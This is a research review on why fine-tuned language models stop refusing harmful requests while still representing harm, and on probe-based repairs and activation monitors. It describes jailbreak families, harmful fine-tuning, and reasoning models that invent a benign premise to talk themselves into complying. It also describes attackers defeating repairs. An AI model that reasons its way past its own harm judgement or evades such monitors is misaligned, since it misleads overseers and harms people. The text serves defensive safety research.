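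### What the drop above layer 19 means

The probes read the final token of the input, so they could detect refusal as well as harmfulness. In its upper layers, an aligned model encodes an opening such as "Sorry" for harmful requests and "Sure" for harmless ones, so a probe could separate the requests by the opening of the reply alone. If fine-tuning makes both replies open the same way, a probe that relies on this difference would fail even if the model still represents the harm elsewhere.

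The identity-shifted model complicates this explanation because it also answered harmful requests, yet its probe results hardly changed. However, the scores of refusal openings fell only about half as much in this model, so it kept more of its refusal signal, possibly enough for the probe. The experiment cannot distinguish lost recognition from a lost refusal signal because it did not probe the last instruction token. At that token, Zhao and colleagues found almost no change in harmfulness scores after harmful fine-tuning.

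Lee and colleagues (2026) found less damage at the final token. Their frozen probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.892 in Llama-3.1-8B, although the original cut-offs often failed. Their deepest probe was at layer 24 of 32, so they would have missed a loss confined to the last quarter of the network. Leong and colleagues also used easier test data, contrasting harmful requests with ordinary instructions, which differ in wording, while Lee and colleagues drew both kinds of prompt from one dataset. The easier test should have produced higher scores, so it can't explain why the older model did worse.

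It is also unclear whether identity-shifting works on newer models. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on several datasets, including the identity-shifting examples of Qi and colleagues. After this training, the model's replies were about as harmful as before. The contrast between the two kinds of data comes from one model from 2023, and nobody appears to have repeated all three tests on a current one.

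### Harmful data in models that write code

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* measured whether models recognized harm, whether they began a refusal, and whether they completed it, though not always in the same models. To test recognition, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on 300 harmful examples. Before and after fine-tuning, they fitted new probes to each model's activations at the final prompt token to separate 300 harmful from 300 harmless cybersecurity requests. The probes' AUROC in the late layers stayed above 0.97, although the fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 97% or 98% of the requests in a separate benchmark.

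This fits the drop that Leong and colleagues saw with frozen probes if harmful data change the direction of the signal in the upper layers. However, the two results come from different models and training data, and part of the 0.97 may come from differences in wording between the two sets of requests.

The same study measured a rotation of this kind, averaging 54.4° across five models, using 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests. The two Llama models raised the average, with rotations of 69° in Llama-3.1-8B and 72° in Llama-3.2-3B, while the other three averaged about 44°. By Tsatsos's formula, a 72° rotation would reduce the AUROC of a frozen probe from 0.97 to about 0.72.

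The description of this measurement doesn't specify the token or the layer. The token matters because a direction computed at the last template token would combine harmfulness with refusal. If the refusal part were 1.4 times as long as the harmfulness part and at right angles to it, fine-tuning that removed only the refusal part would turn the combined direction by about 54°, the average that the study reports. The angle could therefore come from lost refusal, changed recognition, or both. For the same reason, comparing it with the 17° to 35° that Tsatsos measured near the end of the instruction would be misleading.

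The drop in the probability of refusal openings, from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, is clearer. The researchers added up the probabilities that each model assigned to 22 common refusal openings at the start of its reply, so the result does not depend on which reply the model happens to generate. The measure covers only those openings, so it would be too low for a model that declines in other words.

The study also reports that 44% to 55% of the neurons it associates with safety became less active after harmful fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the training suppressed them, because about half would have become less active if training had raised or lowered each neuron's activity at random.

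### Refusals that begin but do not finish

Fine-tuning on harmful data does not always stop a model from beginning its reply with a refusal. In another experiment, the same researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CyberStrike, a dataset about offensive cybersecurity, and sent it 110 harmful requests. They grouped the requests by how likely the model was to begin its reply with a refusal.

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refusals that turned into harmful answers |
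|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

The model kept a substantial probability of opening with a refusal on every request, yet in three quarters of the cases it started to refuse and then gave harmful content. General harmful data instead cut the same model's probability of opening with a refusal from 0.86 to 0.05. The two measurements used different test requests, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it resembles the one in Llama 2. Depending on the training data, fine-tuning can remove safe behaviour by damaging mainly the start of a refusal or mainly the rest of it.

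The subject of the harmful data poorly predicted the damage. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three harmful datasets of 300 examples each, two about cybersecurity and one about general topics. The general dataset led to the highest rates of harmful answers on all three benchmarks of malicious coding requests, between 92% and 98%.

Harmful fine-tuning in the study also raised the five models' average refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 4% to 59%, which is hard to explain. The same models answered about 95% of harmful coding requests, so they appear to have refused harmless questions more often than harmful ones. This comparison is imperfect because the tests cover different subjects and the XSTest figure leaves out replies that the judge considered unusable. But if the result is correct, harmful training doesn't simply make a model comply with everything, and researchers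 should also probe whether the model now represents harmless requests as harmful.

### Harmless instructions

There is little direct evidence about recognition after harmless fine-tuning. Heimann and Jacob found that the harm gap was nearly unchanged after training on mathematics problems, but this is only behavioural evidence.

*DataShield* includes one of the few internal measurements, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers computed a harm direction at the last prompt token. They computed a compliance direction by subtracting average activations over refusals from those over harmful replies. They compared how far harmful requests lay along each direction before and after fine-tuning. Their harm direction points from harmful towards harmless, so a higher score means a request looks more harmless.

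After fine-tuning, the harm score rose slightly but stayed near zero, while the compliance score rose much more, starting in the middle layers. The model thus represented harmful requests as slightly more harmless, and its tendency to comply increased considerably. The researchers acknowledge that these scores cannot show whether the model now classifies harmful requests as harmless. As a further check, they plotted the activations in two dimensions, and harmful and harmless requests formed distinct groups both before and after fine-tuning.

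This evidence cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that harmless fine-tuning does not impair recognition. A two-dimensional plot can show that two groups remain apart, but it doesn't show the AUROC or whether a detector with a fixed cut-off would still work. The harmless prompts used to find the harm direction also came from Alpaca, one of the paper's two fine-tuning datasets, and training on Alpaca could change how a model represents such prompts in particular.

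Two other studies help explain which harmless data remove refusal, although they did not probe recognition. *Safety Offset Learning* relates the damage to how likely the aligned model was to refuse an example's instruction before training, and to whether the training answer complies or refuses. The model would already have answered most ordinary instructions. Training on a hundred of the Alpaca examples ranked as most harmful to safety barely changed the harmfulness of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. After training on the paper's own dataset, SafeOff, the model's replies to harmful requests had harmfulness scores from 2 to 5, with many at 5.

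This makes sense if training mainly weakens the link between a refusal signal and a refusal. An example that the model would have answered anyway produces little of that signal, so training on it barely changes the link. Models trained on refusals in the same paper gave no harmful answers, but they did not refuse selectively either, so data that prevent harmful compliance can also reduce the harm gap.

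*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) fine-tuned models on Dolly, a harmless dataset, and rated the harmfulness of their replies from 0 to 1. The ratings were 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.20 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-32B, well above those of the original models. The same training produced ratings of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.15 in versions of these models that had a small part of their weights pruned beforehand to reduce harmful responses. Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore seems to restore access to an ability that the model already had, and the effect is weaker when that ability is impaired. These results locate part of the problem in how the model produces harmful replies, but they do not show whether it recognises harmful requests.

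### Models that reason themselves into complying

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often create them by training a chat model further on mathematics, science or code. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that this training can remove refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful. They gave 313 harmful requests to reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and to the original models from which these were built. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, and the reasoning models to between 60% and 95%.

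In 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained an argument for complying. For example, in response to a request for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details, one model's chain of thought included the assumption that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found no phrases typical of these arguments, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the training data of one of the models, s1.1-7B.

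In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought also acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. When the researchers asked the models whether each request was safe or unsafe, the models answered "unsafe" for 95% to 99% of them. This test measures the model's judgement of harm, not just whether a probe can decode it. However, all the requests were harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The result would be stronger if the models had also classified harmless requests correctly.

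The best evidence about the effect of training comes from s1.1-7B, because its developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only 1,000 reasoning examples. Yong and Bach computed a compliance direction and a perceived-harm direction in the Qwen model, then used them to score both models at the last token of the prompt. On harmful requests, the compliance score was strongly negative for the Qwen model and strongly positive for s1.1-7B. The compliance scores diverged mainly in the later layers.

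The conclusion about perceived harm depended on how the researchers computed the direction. With a direction taken from activations over prompts, both models scored harmful requests as clearly harmful. With one taken from activations over replies, the scores were negative, which would mean that the requests looked safe to the models. The prompt version is closer to the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues and suggests that recognition survived the training.

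Perceived harm also fell while s1.1-7B wrote its chain of thought. In 102 cases that the researchers had checked by hand, a self-jailbreaking sentence lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9 on average and raised the compliance score by 3.1. As a control, they regenerated each sentence until it no longer argued for complying, and the two scores then changed by only 0.1 and −0.2. The drop in perceived harm appeared whichever way they computed the direction.

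The model refused more often when it was steered back towards perceived harm after a self-jailbreaking sentence, so the lower harm signal was part of the reason it complied.

This differs from the damage that harmful examples cause, because the model recognises the harm at first and then adds a false premise that makes the request look less harmful. A real security test is less harmful than a theft, so the harm signal may be responding correctly to the text. Adding the same sentences to the original Qwen model's prompts also weakened its refusal. So the training seems to have changed how often the model writes such sentences and how readily it complies, more than how it represents harm.

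Self-jailbreaking explains only some of the harmful answers. In the rest, the reasoning models complied without an argument of this kind.

### The drop just before the answer

A harm or refusal signal could also persist through the chain of thought and fail only at the end. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* with a probe that predicts refusal. They trained it on last-layer activations at the final token before the answer, using harmful requests that the models refused and harmless requests that the models answered. The probe was more than 95% accurate on new examples. They then applied it to every token of the prompt and the chain of thought.

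In reasoning models with poor safety behaviour, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at a value similar to that of better-aligned models. It then dropped steeply over the last few tokens, which close the chain of thought and lead into the answer. Models with better safety behaviour, such as Phi-4 and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. The drop was larger in deeper layers. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and led to more refusals.

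The researchers traced the drop to a few attention heads in the deeper layers that reduce the refusal score at the closing tokens. Switching off 3% of the heads lowered the rate of harmful answers below 10%. The rest of the model could therefore still produce refusals, which something in the final step had suppressed. The researchers caution that the intervention may also affect other abilities, because one head can serve several purposes.

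The probe cannot show whether the earlier signal is harm recognition or refusal. It contrasts refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, so it mixes the two, as the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues does. The high score during the reasoning could mean that the models represent the request as harmful but have not decided to refuse. The researchers also fitted the probe only at the final position, so its scores are less reliable at earlier tokens. Part of the apparent drop might come from applying the probe to text unlike the text it was fitted on. The better-aligned models provide a partial check on this, because the same method found little or no drop in them.

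The study also doesn't show that reasoning training caused the drop. Yin and colleagues compared poorly aligned reasoning models with better-aligned ones, not the same model before and after reasoning training. The models differ in developer, starting point and amount of safety training. DeepSeek's distilled models, in which the drop was clear, came from pretrained models, so they may never have refused reliably. The drop could reflect missing safety training instead of damage.

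Tsatsos's transferred probes kept working on the same series of distilled models, which supports the view that recognition survives reasoning training. However, he read them at the prompt and didn't follow them through the chain of thought. A direct test would run a chat model and its reasoning-trained successor on the same harmful requests and chains of thought, with separate frozen probes for harm and refusal. If only the successor's refusal score dropped at the closing tokens, the training would be the likely cause.

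## Repairing refusal by reconnecting it to recognition

Many fine-tuned models still represent the harm in a request after they stop refusing it. This suggests that a developer could restore refusal with little data, by training the model to refuse based on that representation instead of teaching it again which requests are harmful.

A quick return of refusals would not confirm this hypothesis, because a model can learn from a few examples to open every reply with "I'm sorry" without recognizing harm. If a repair connects refusal to recognition, the model should refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, so over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) is a sign that the repair bypassed recognition.

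A developer who still has the original weights can also repair refusal without building a new connection, by subtracting part of the change that fine-tuning made. This may restore the model's original connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), a training method from Chua and colleagues, comes closest to the hypothesis. Some jailbreaks suppress a model's refusal direction but leave its harmfulness direction active. HARC trains the model to activate both directions on harmful requests, so that it refuses when it recognises harm.

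The training produces a LoRA update. For each request, the researchers measure how strongly the model activates each direction:

*p*ₕ = cos(activation at the last instruction token, harmfulness direction)

*p*ᵣ = cos(activation at the last template token, refusal direction)

The training then minimises a loss, a number that is larger the further the model is from the desired behaviour:

loss on a harmful request = max(0, 0.5 − *p*ₕ) + max(0, 0.5 − *p*ᵣ)

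loss on a harmless request = max(0, *p*ₕ) + max(0, *p*ᵣ)

For a harmful request with *p*ₕ = 0.6 and *p*ᵣ = 0.1, the first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so the training strengthens only refusal. If different wording lowers *p*ₕ to 0.2, the loss rises to 0.7 and the training strengthens both signals. HARC therefore connects recognition to refusal and also strengthens recognition where it is weak.

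The researchers apply the same loss to the model's replies, averaging the activations over the first 32 tokens. For replies, the harmfulness direction runs from harmless answers to harmful ones, and the refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals. They need this second loss because some disguised requests look harmless to the model until it starts to answer.

The training loss has two more terms. One trains the model to refuse harmful requests. The other penalises the model when its next-word probabilities on harmless requests differ from the original model's, and has ten times the weight of any other term.

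HARC measures the coupling loss in at most four layers, chosen by a score that favours layers where the harmfulness and refusal directions differ. These were layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. The directions shift as the weights change, so HARC recomputes them every 200 steps and blends the new versions with the old.

After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more alike in the chosen layers and in the layers after them. This suggests that training connected the two directions, since they are nearly unrelated in the late layers of the original Llama. However, the loss is the sum of two separate terms, so a model could also reach a low loss by detecting harm in two independent ways. To distinguish these possibilities, one could suppress the harmfulness direction in the trained model and check whether refusals fall.

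### What HARC achieved and what it cost

Chua and colleagues tested HARC with four kinds of jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to between 0 and 1. They call this average an attack success rate, but a value of 0.09 means that the average harmfulness score was low, not that 9% of the attacks succeeded.

They compare HARC with six baselines, including the original model without further training. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same refusals and ordinary conversations as HARC but no coupling loss. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model to prefer a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same request. Circuit Breakers and RepBend both change how a model represents harmful content. CAST adds a refusal direction while the model runs and involves no training. In the table, over-refusal is the share of harmless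 XSTest questions that the model refused, and capability is the average score on five general benchmarks.

| Method | Llama: harm score | Llama: over-refusal | Llama: capability | Qwen: harm score | Qwen: over-refusal | Qwen: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.668 | 0.632 | 9.1% | 0.714 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.647 | 0.257 | 33.9% | 0.630 |
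| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.645 | 0.324 | 16.5% | 0.703 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.666 | 0.509 | 5.7% | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.551 | 0.019 | 100.0% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.559 | 0.589 | 12.6% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.670 | 0.133 | 2.6% | 0.717 |

Some methods had lower harm scores than HARC, but they refused far more harmless questions. RepBend, for example, made Qwen refuse all of them. HARC lowered both the harm score and over-refusal and left capability unchanged, as the hypothesis predicts. Its lead over Circuit Breakers was modest on Llama and large on Qwen. However, Circuit Breakers worked poorly on Qwen even after the researchers adjusted its settings, so their version may not show the method at its best. They ran HARC three times, with similar results, but ran each baseline only once.

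HARC also worked on larger models, but with a larger increase in over-refusal. It lowered the harm score from 0.618 to 0.064 in Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 in Qwen2.5-72B. On CoCoNot, a second test of over-refusal, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen. The paper describes over-refusal at this scale as close to the original, which understates the increase for Qwen.

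### How much of the gain comes from the coupling

The researchers also added the parts of HARC one at a time, which shows what the coupling contributes. The harm scores from this test cover only three of the four jailbreaks, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Training | Llama: harm score | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: harm score | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
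| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples, with the penalty for drifting from the original | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, with the coupling losses (HARC) | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Training on refusal examples alone made both models refuse more requests of every kind, harmful and harmless. The penalty brought over-refusal back to the original level or below, but weakened the protection against jailbreaks. Adding the coupling losses roughly halved the remaining harm score and reduced over-refusal further. This is the best evidence that training on the harm signal itself makes refusal more selective.

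CodeAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a request as code, limits this conclusion. The models represented these prompts much like harmless ones, and HARC lowered the harm score only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen, although it nearly eliminated two of the other jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues conclude that HARC amplifies an existing recognition signal rather than creating one. This would support the hypothesis, since the repair would fail exactly where recognition is missing.

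Their explanation of why it fails, that the loss barely affects activations at right angles to the two directions, is less convincing. Cosine similarity changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles, so the loss as written should push hardest there. The training prompts may instead have been too unlike disguised code for the effect to carry over.

The other jailbreaks do not clearly support their conclusion either. PAIR rewords requests so that Llama does not represent them as harmful at first, yet HARC lowered PAIR's harm score from 0.470 to 0.060. Training on refusal examples alone lowered it to 0.047, so the model learned to resist this jailbreak without any coupling.

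### HARC starts from intact models

Chua and colleagues trained only aligned models that still refused, so their results show that coupling can make working refusal more reliable, but not that it can restore refusal after fine-tuning has removed it.

HARC would be harder to apply to a damaged model because it computes its refusal direction for replies from examples of the model refusing, and a damaged model may not refuse anything. A developer could take the refusals from the original model, but fine-tuning may have rotated the directions. The prompt directions would be easier to compute because they require only harmful and harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found that a direction computed this way in fine-tuned models could still trigger refusal.

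The researchers tested whether the connection between recognition and refusal survives later fine-tuning. After training on about 160 harmful examples, the HARC version of Llama-3.1-8B was as vulnerable as the original model, and the version trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning failed about as quickly. The Circuit Breakers version partly resisted until about 400 examples. The researchers suggest that HARC changes only a small part of what the model represents, which both preserves capability and makes HARC easy to undo.

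### Training against a harm probe

*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (preprint, September 2026) test a repair on models that do not refuse. Both papers use the same kinds of starting model, the same training objective and the same three ways of handling the probe, so they are probably two versions of one project, with the preprint being the later and fuller one.

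The preprint's two starting models were a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, whose developer never gave it a mechanism for moderating its answers. Neither model had lost its refusal through fine-tuning, so this is not a direct test of repair after fine-tuning.

The researchers first fitted a probe on 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies. In each of the 50 training steps, the model then wrote its own replies to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The probe gave every token in these replies a score *z*, which is positive if the activation looks harmful. With a single probe, the loss is

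average over tokens of max(0, 1 + *z*)

A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the sum, one with a score of −0.5 adds 0.5, and one with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing. As in HARC, a second term penalises changes in how the model handles ordinary instructions.

This loss contains no examples of refusals. It penalises activations that look harmful, so any reply that avoids them lowers the loss.

### Fixed and updated probes

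With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers. The training had only shifted the activations past the probe's boundary, and a newly fitted probe could still separate harmful replies from harmless ones about as well as before.

The researchers then updated the probe after every step, using the current model's activations for the same 1,500 labelled replies. The probe followed the harm signal as it moved, and the probe's direction turned by up to about 90° during training. Shifting the activations now lowered the loss only briefly, so the replies had to change.

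The table shows how harmful the replies to 40 new harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results in the last column come from using 16 probes at once, each of which can have a curved boundary.

| Starting model | Before training | Fixed probe | Updated probe | 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3 8B without refusal | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

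The intact Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.09 on the same requests. Small differences mean little. What appears to be the same repaired Llama model scored 0.05, 0.09 and 0.13 in repeated evaluations, partly because the researchers changed the judge.

The method needed relatively little data. On Mistral, it gave a better balance of safety and general ability than DPO when both used between 500 and 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless replies, and DPO caught up only with 5,000 pairs. Mistral already separated harmful from harmless replies well, with a probe AUROC of 0.88, although it rarely refused. This supports part of the hypothesis, that a model with a harm signal can learn safe behaviour from a small dataset.

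### Repaired models that rarely refuse

Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the replies from the selected models with updated probes, so their safe behaviour mostly took other forms. Many replies treated the request as a harmless one. For example, a request for a message harassing a colleague produced a friendly message of support. Others looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a program with its essential parts missing. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text that repeated phrases or trailed off.

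The ICML paper calls such behaviour "natural refusals", but broken text is not a useful refusal. A model can get a low harm score either by recognising a request as harmful and steering away from it, or by ceasing to produce coherent text on certain subjects. The selected models kept at least 95% of their average score on general benchmarks, but those benchmarks contain only harmless tasks.

The models refused at most 6% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 1% or 2% before training. This suggests little over-refusal, but the test classifies replies only as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, so it could miss cases where the model misreads a harmless question or answers it with empty text.

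The training seems to have built a new safety mechanism rather than restored the old one. Removing the refusal direction raised the intact Llama's harm score from 0.09 to 0.76, but it changed the scores of the models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and +0.07. The new behaviour therefore does not depend on the direction that normally controls refusal, so the experiment does not show whether training can reconnect recognition to the original refusal mechanism.

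### Harmless data can undo the repair

The preprint also reports whether the new behaviour survives further fine-tuning. The researchers trained four repaired Llama models and the intact Llama 3 8B Instruct on 400 conversations, repeating each run with three random seeds. When all the conversations were harmless, the harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 for the model repaired with 16 updated probes and from 0.08 to 0.91 for another repaired model. The intact model's score barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12.

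The harmless conversations came from Magpie, a dataset built by prompting aligned models. Training on such data may cause little damage, since Fraser and colleagues found little from training on a model's own answers. The intact Llama's stable score fits this and makes the repaired models' collapse more striking.

When at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, every model, including the intact one, scored between 0.66 and 0.87. Ordinary safety training was therefore more durable only against harmless data.

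The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the repair was a small update on top of a model without refusal and that further training overrode it. The experiment doesn't show whether probe training made the refusal easy to lose, because it includes no model that started without refusal and then learned it in another way, such as from examples of refusals. If such a model lost its refusal just as fast, the cause would be the starting model and not the method.

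A surviving harm signal may make it easy to train safe behaviour, but this result shows that easy training does not make that behaviour as stable as the original. A company that repaired a model this way and then fine-tuned it again on harmless data could lose the repair without noticing.

### Choosing repair data by the size of the refusal drop

Yin and colleagues tried to reduce the data needed to repair reasoning models. In the poorly aligned models they studied, the refusal score stays high during the chain of thought and drops just before the answer. If these models already have a refusal signal, the most useful training examples should be those on which it drops the most.

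Their method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, ranks the examples in a safety dataset by

misalignment score = |average refusal score during the plateau − refusal score at the final step|

Here the plateau is the stable stretch of high scores before the drop. An example with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.2 gets 0.7, while one with a plateau of 0.9 and a final score of 0.85 gets 0.05. The researchers then fine-tune the model only on the highest-ranked examples. Because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, it would rank a rise at the end as highly as a drop of the same size, but rises should be rare in models that show the drop.

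The paper reports that 1.7% of the examples improved safety about as much as the full dataset did. Its introduction puts the figure at 1.3% and reports that this was enough to bring the rate of harmful answers on benchmarks of harmful requests below 5%. Both figures are shares of a larger dataset, so they show that most of the data was redundant, but they don't show that a few examples are enough.

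This repair comes closest of the trained ones to restoring an existing connection, because the training targets the point where a refusal signal disappears. The researchers' experiment switching off attention heads also suggests that the signal was strong enough to cause refusal once nothing suppressed it.

However, the probe they use to rank examples does not separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. They also report comparable safety gains when a language model judges which examples to use. That method ignores the model's activations, so the small amount of data may be enough for reasons unrelated to the refusal drop.

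Some of the reasoning models may also never have refused reliably, in which case the fine-tuning taught them something new.

### Removing the largest parts of the update

Lee and colleagues repaired models that had lost their refusal through fine-tuning, and they used no safety data. Their method requires the original weights. Subtracting these from the fine-tuned weights gives the update, which in a LoRA fine-tune of rank 16 is a sum of at most 16 simple components for each weight matrix:

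update = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆*u*₁₆*v*₁₆ᵀ

The numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the sizes of the components, and *u* and *v* are directions in the matrix's output and input. The researchers removed the two largest components from every changed matrix.

The researchers tested this repair, which removes the two largest components of the fine-tuning update, on four models fine-tuned on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds each. Wherever fine-tuning had removed refusal, the repair brought the refusal rate on harmful requests back to between 0.76 and 1.00. Removing two random directions instead never raised it above 0.26. Part of this difference may arise because the two largest components make up more of the update than two random directions do.

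The repair also passed a control with harmless requests, which suggests that it did not cause much over-refusal.

The repair undoes part of the update, so it is weak evidence about whether recognition had survived. The original weights support both harm recognition and refusal, and moving back towards them would restore either one. The result does show that a small part of the update caused most of the loss of refusal, and that the remaining components were not enough to suppress refusal.

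### When the removal stops working

Lee and colleagues obtained these results by applying LoRA only to the attention matrices and making three passes through the data. They then changed these settings for Llama-3.1-8B and measured what share of the original refusal rate the repair recovered.

| Fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B | Share of refusal recovered |
|---|---|
| Attention matrices only, three passes | 0.99 |
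| Attention and MLP matrices | 0.74 |
| Eight passes | 0.35 |

A customer could easily make both changes for ordinary reasons, without trying to evade the repair. An attacker who knew about the repair defeated it completely.

Developers would need a warning before the repair fails, so the researchers built a detector that examines only how the size of the update is distributed across its components. They calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of the same model. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless updates, it caught 3 of the 14 cases where the repair had failed. Ten of the 11 cases it missed were ordinary fine-tunes.

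Removing components also removes some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. In nine models fine-tuned on mixtures of useful and harmful data, removing the four largest components restored refusal to between 0.98 and 1.00. When the researchers removed only the smallest number of components needed to restore refusal in each model, the models kept 98% of the improvement in how much probability they gave to the correct answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely their own answers matched the reference text. That number varied with the share of harmful data, and the sizes of the update's components did not predict it.

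Lee and colleagues also compared a method that projects the update onto directions that distinguish aligned from unaligned models with shrinking the whole update by a matched amount. The projection restored more refusal than shrinking did after ordinary harmful fine-tuning, but not after fine-tuning by attackers who tried to defeat such repairs. A repair that seems to target safety may therefore work partly because it makes the update smaller, so tests of such repairs need this comparison.

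### Little data is not proof of reconnection

The experiments differ in what they repaired and how much safety data they needed.

| Method | Starting models | Safety data |
|---|---|---|
| HARC | Aligned models that still refuse | 4,000 steps with 12 harmful requests each, or 48,000 counting repeats |
| Training against updated probes | Models without refusal | 1,500 labelled replies and at most 400 harmful prompts |
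| Choosing data by the refusal drop | Reasoning models that often comply | 1.3% or 1.7% of a larger safety dataset |
| Removing the largest components | Models fine-tuned on harmful data | None, but the original weights |

The small amount of data needed to restore refusal fits the hypothesis that the model still recognises harm, but it would also be unsurprising if the model didn't. Ten harmful examples can be enough to remove refusal, so a few hundred safety examples might restore it just as easily.

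A more direct test would take an aligned model that has lost its refusal through fine-tuning, count how many safety examples it needs to recover its original harm gap, and compare that with the count for a model whose recognition is also damaged. The Llama 2 model that Leong and colleagues trained on ten harmful examples could be the second model, if its probe's failure above layer 19 reflects lost recognition. If the hypothesis is right, the model with intact recognition would need clearly fewer examples. If both needed about the same number, the surviving signal would matter less for repair than the probe results suggest.

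## Using the surviving recognition to monitor fine-tuned models

If a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer refuses them, a developer can add a monitor instead of repairing the model. The monitor is a small program that computes a harm score from the model's activations for each request and blocks the request when the score is high. Because the model is left unchanged, it keeps everything it learned in fine-tuning. This works only if the score still separates harmful from harmless requests well enough to act on after fine-tuning.

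### How Latent Guard classifies a request

Zhao and colleagues built their monitor, Latent Guard, from the belief of harmfulness. For each chat model, they sampled 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and averaged each group's activations at the last instruction token in each layer. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca and from the XSTest questions that the model answered. They also included harmful requests that the model had accepted, where there were any, because this improved the results.

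For a new request, Latent Guard computes the belief of harmfulness from these two means and labels the request harmful if the result is positive. The question about killing a Python process, which scored −0.30 in the earlier made-up example, would pass even though the model refuses it. The method adds little computation because the model computes these activations anyway, and the label is available before the reply begins.

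The researchers tested Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's classifier, on requests that the chat model had handled wrongly: jailbreaks that had worked, harmless XSTest questions it had refused, and harmful SORRY-Bench requests it had accepted. The table gives the percentage that each detector classified correctly.

| Chat model | Detector | Optimised strings | Persuasion | Role-play templates | Refused harmless | Accepted harmful |
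|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

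Latent Guard was more accurate in 11 of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in three. Its advantage was clearest on persuasion prompts, where, on Qwen 2, it caught 75.0% and Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%.

Four of the five columns contain only harmful requests, so they show how many each detector caught. Only the column of refused harmless questions measures false alarms. Those questions come from XSTest, which also supplied some of the data for Latent Guard's harmless mean, so this test is easier for Latent Guard than for Llama Guard 3.

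### Weak results on unfamiliar data

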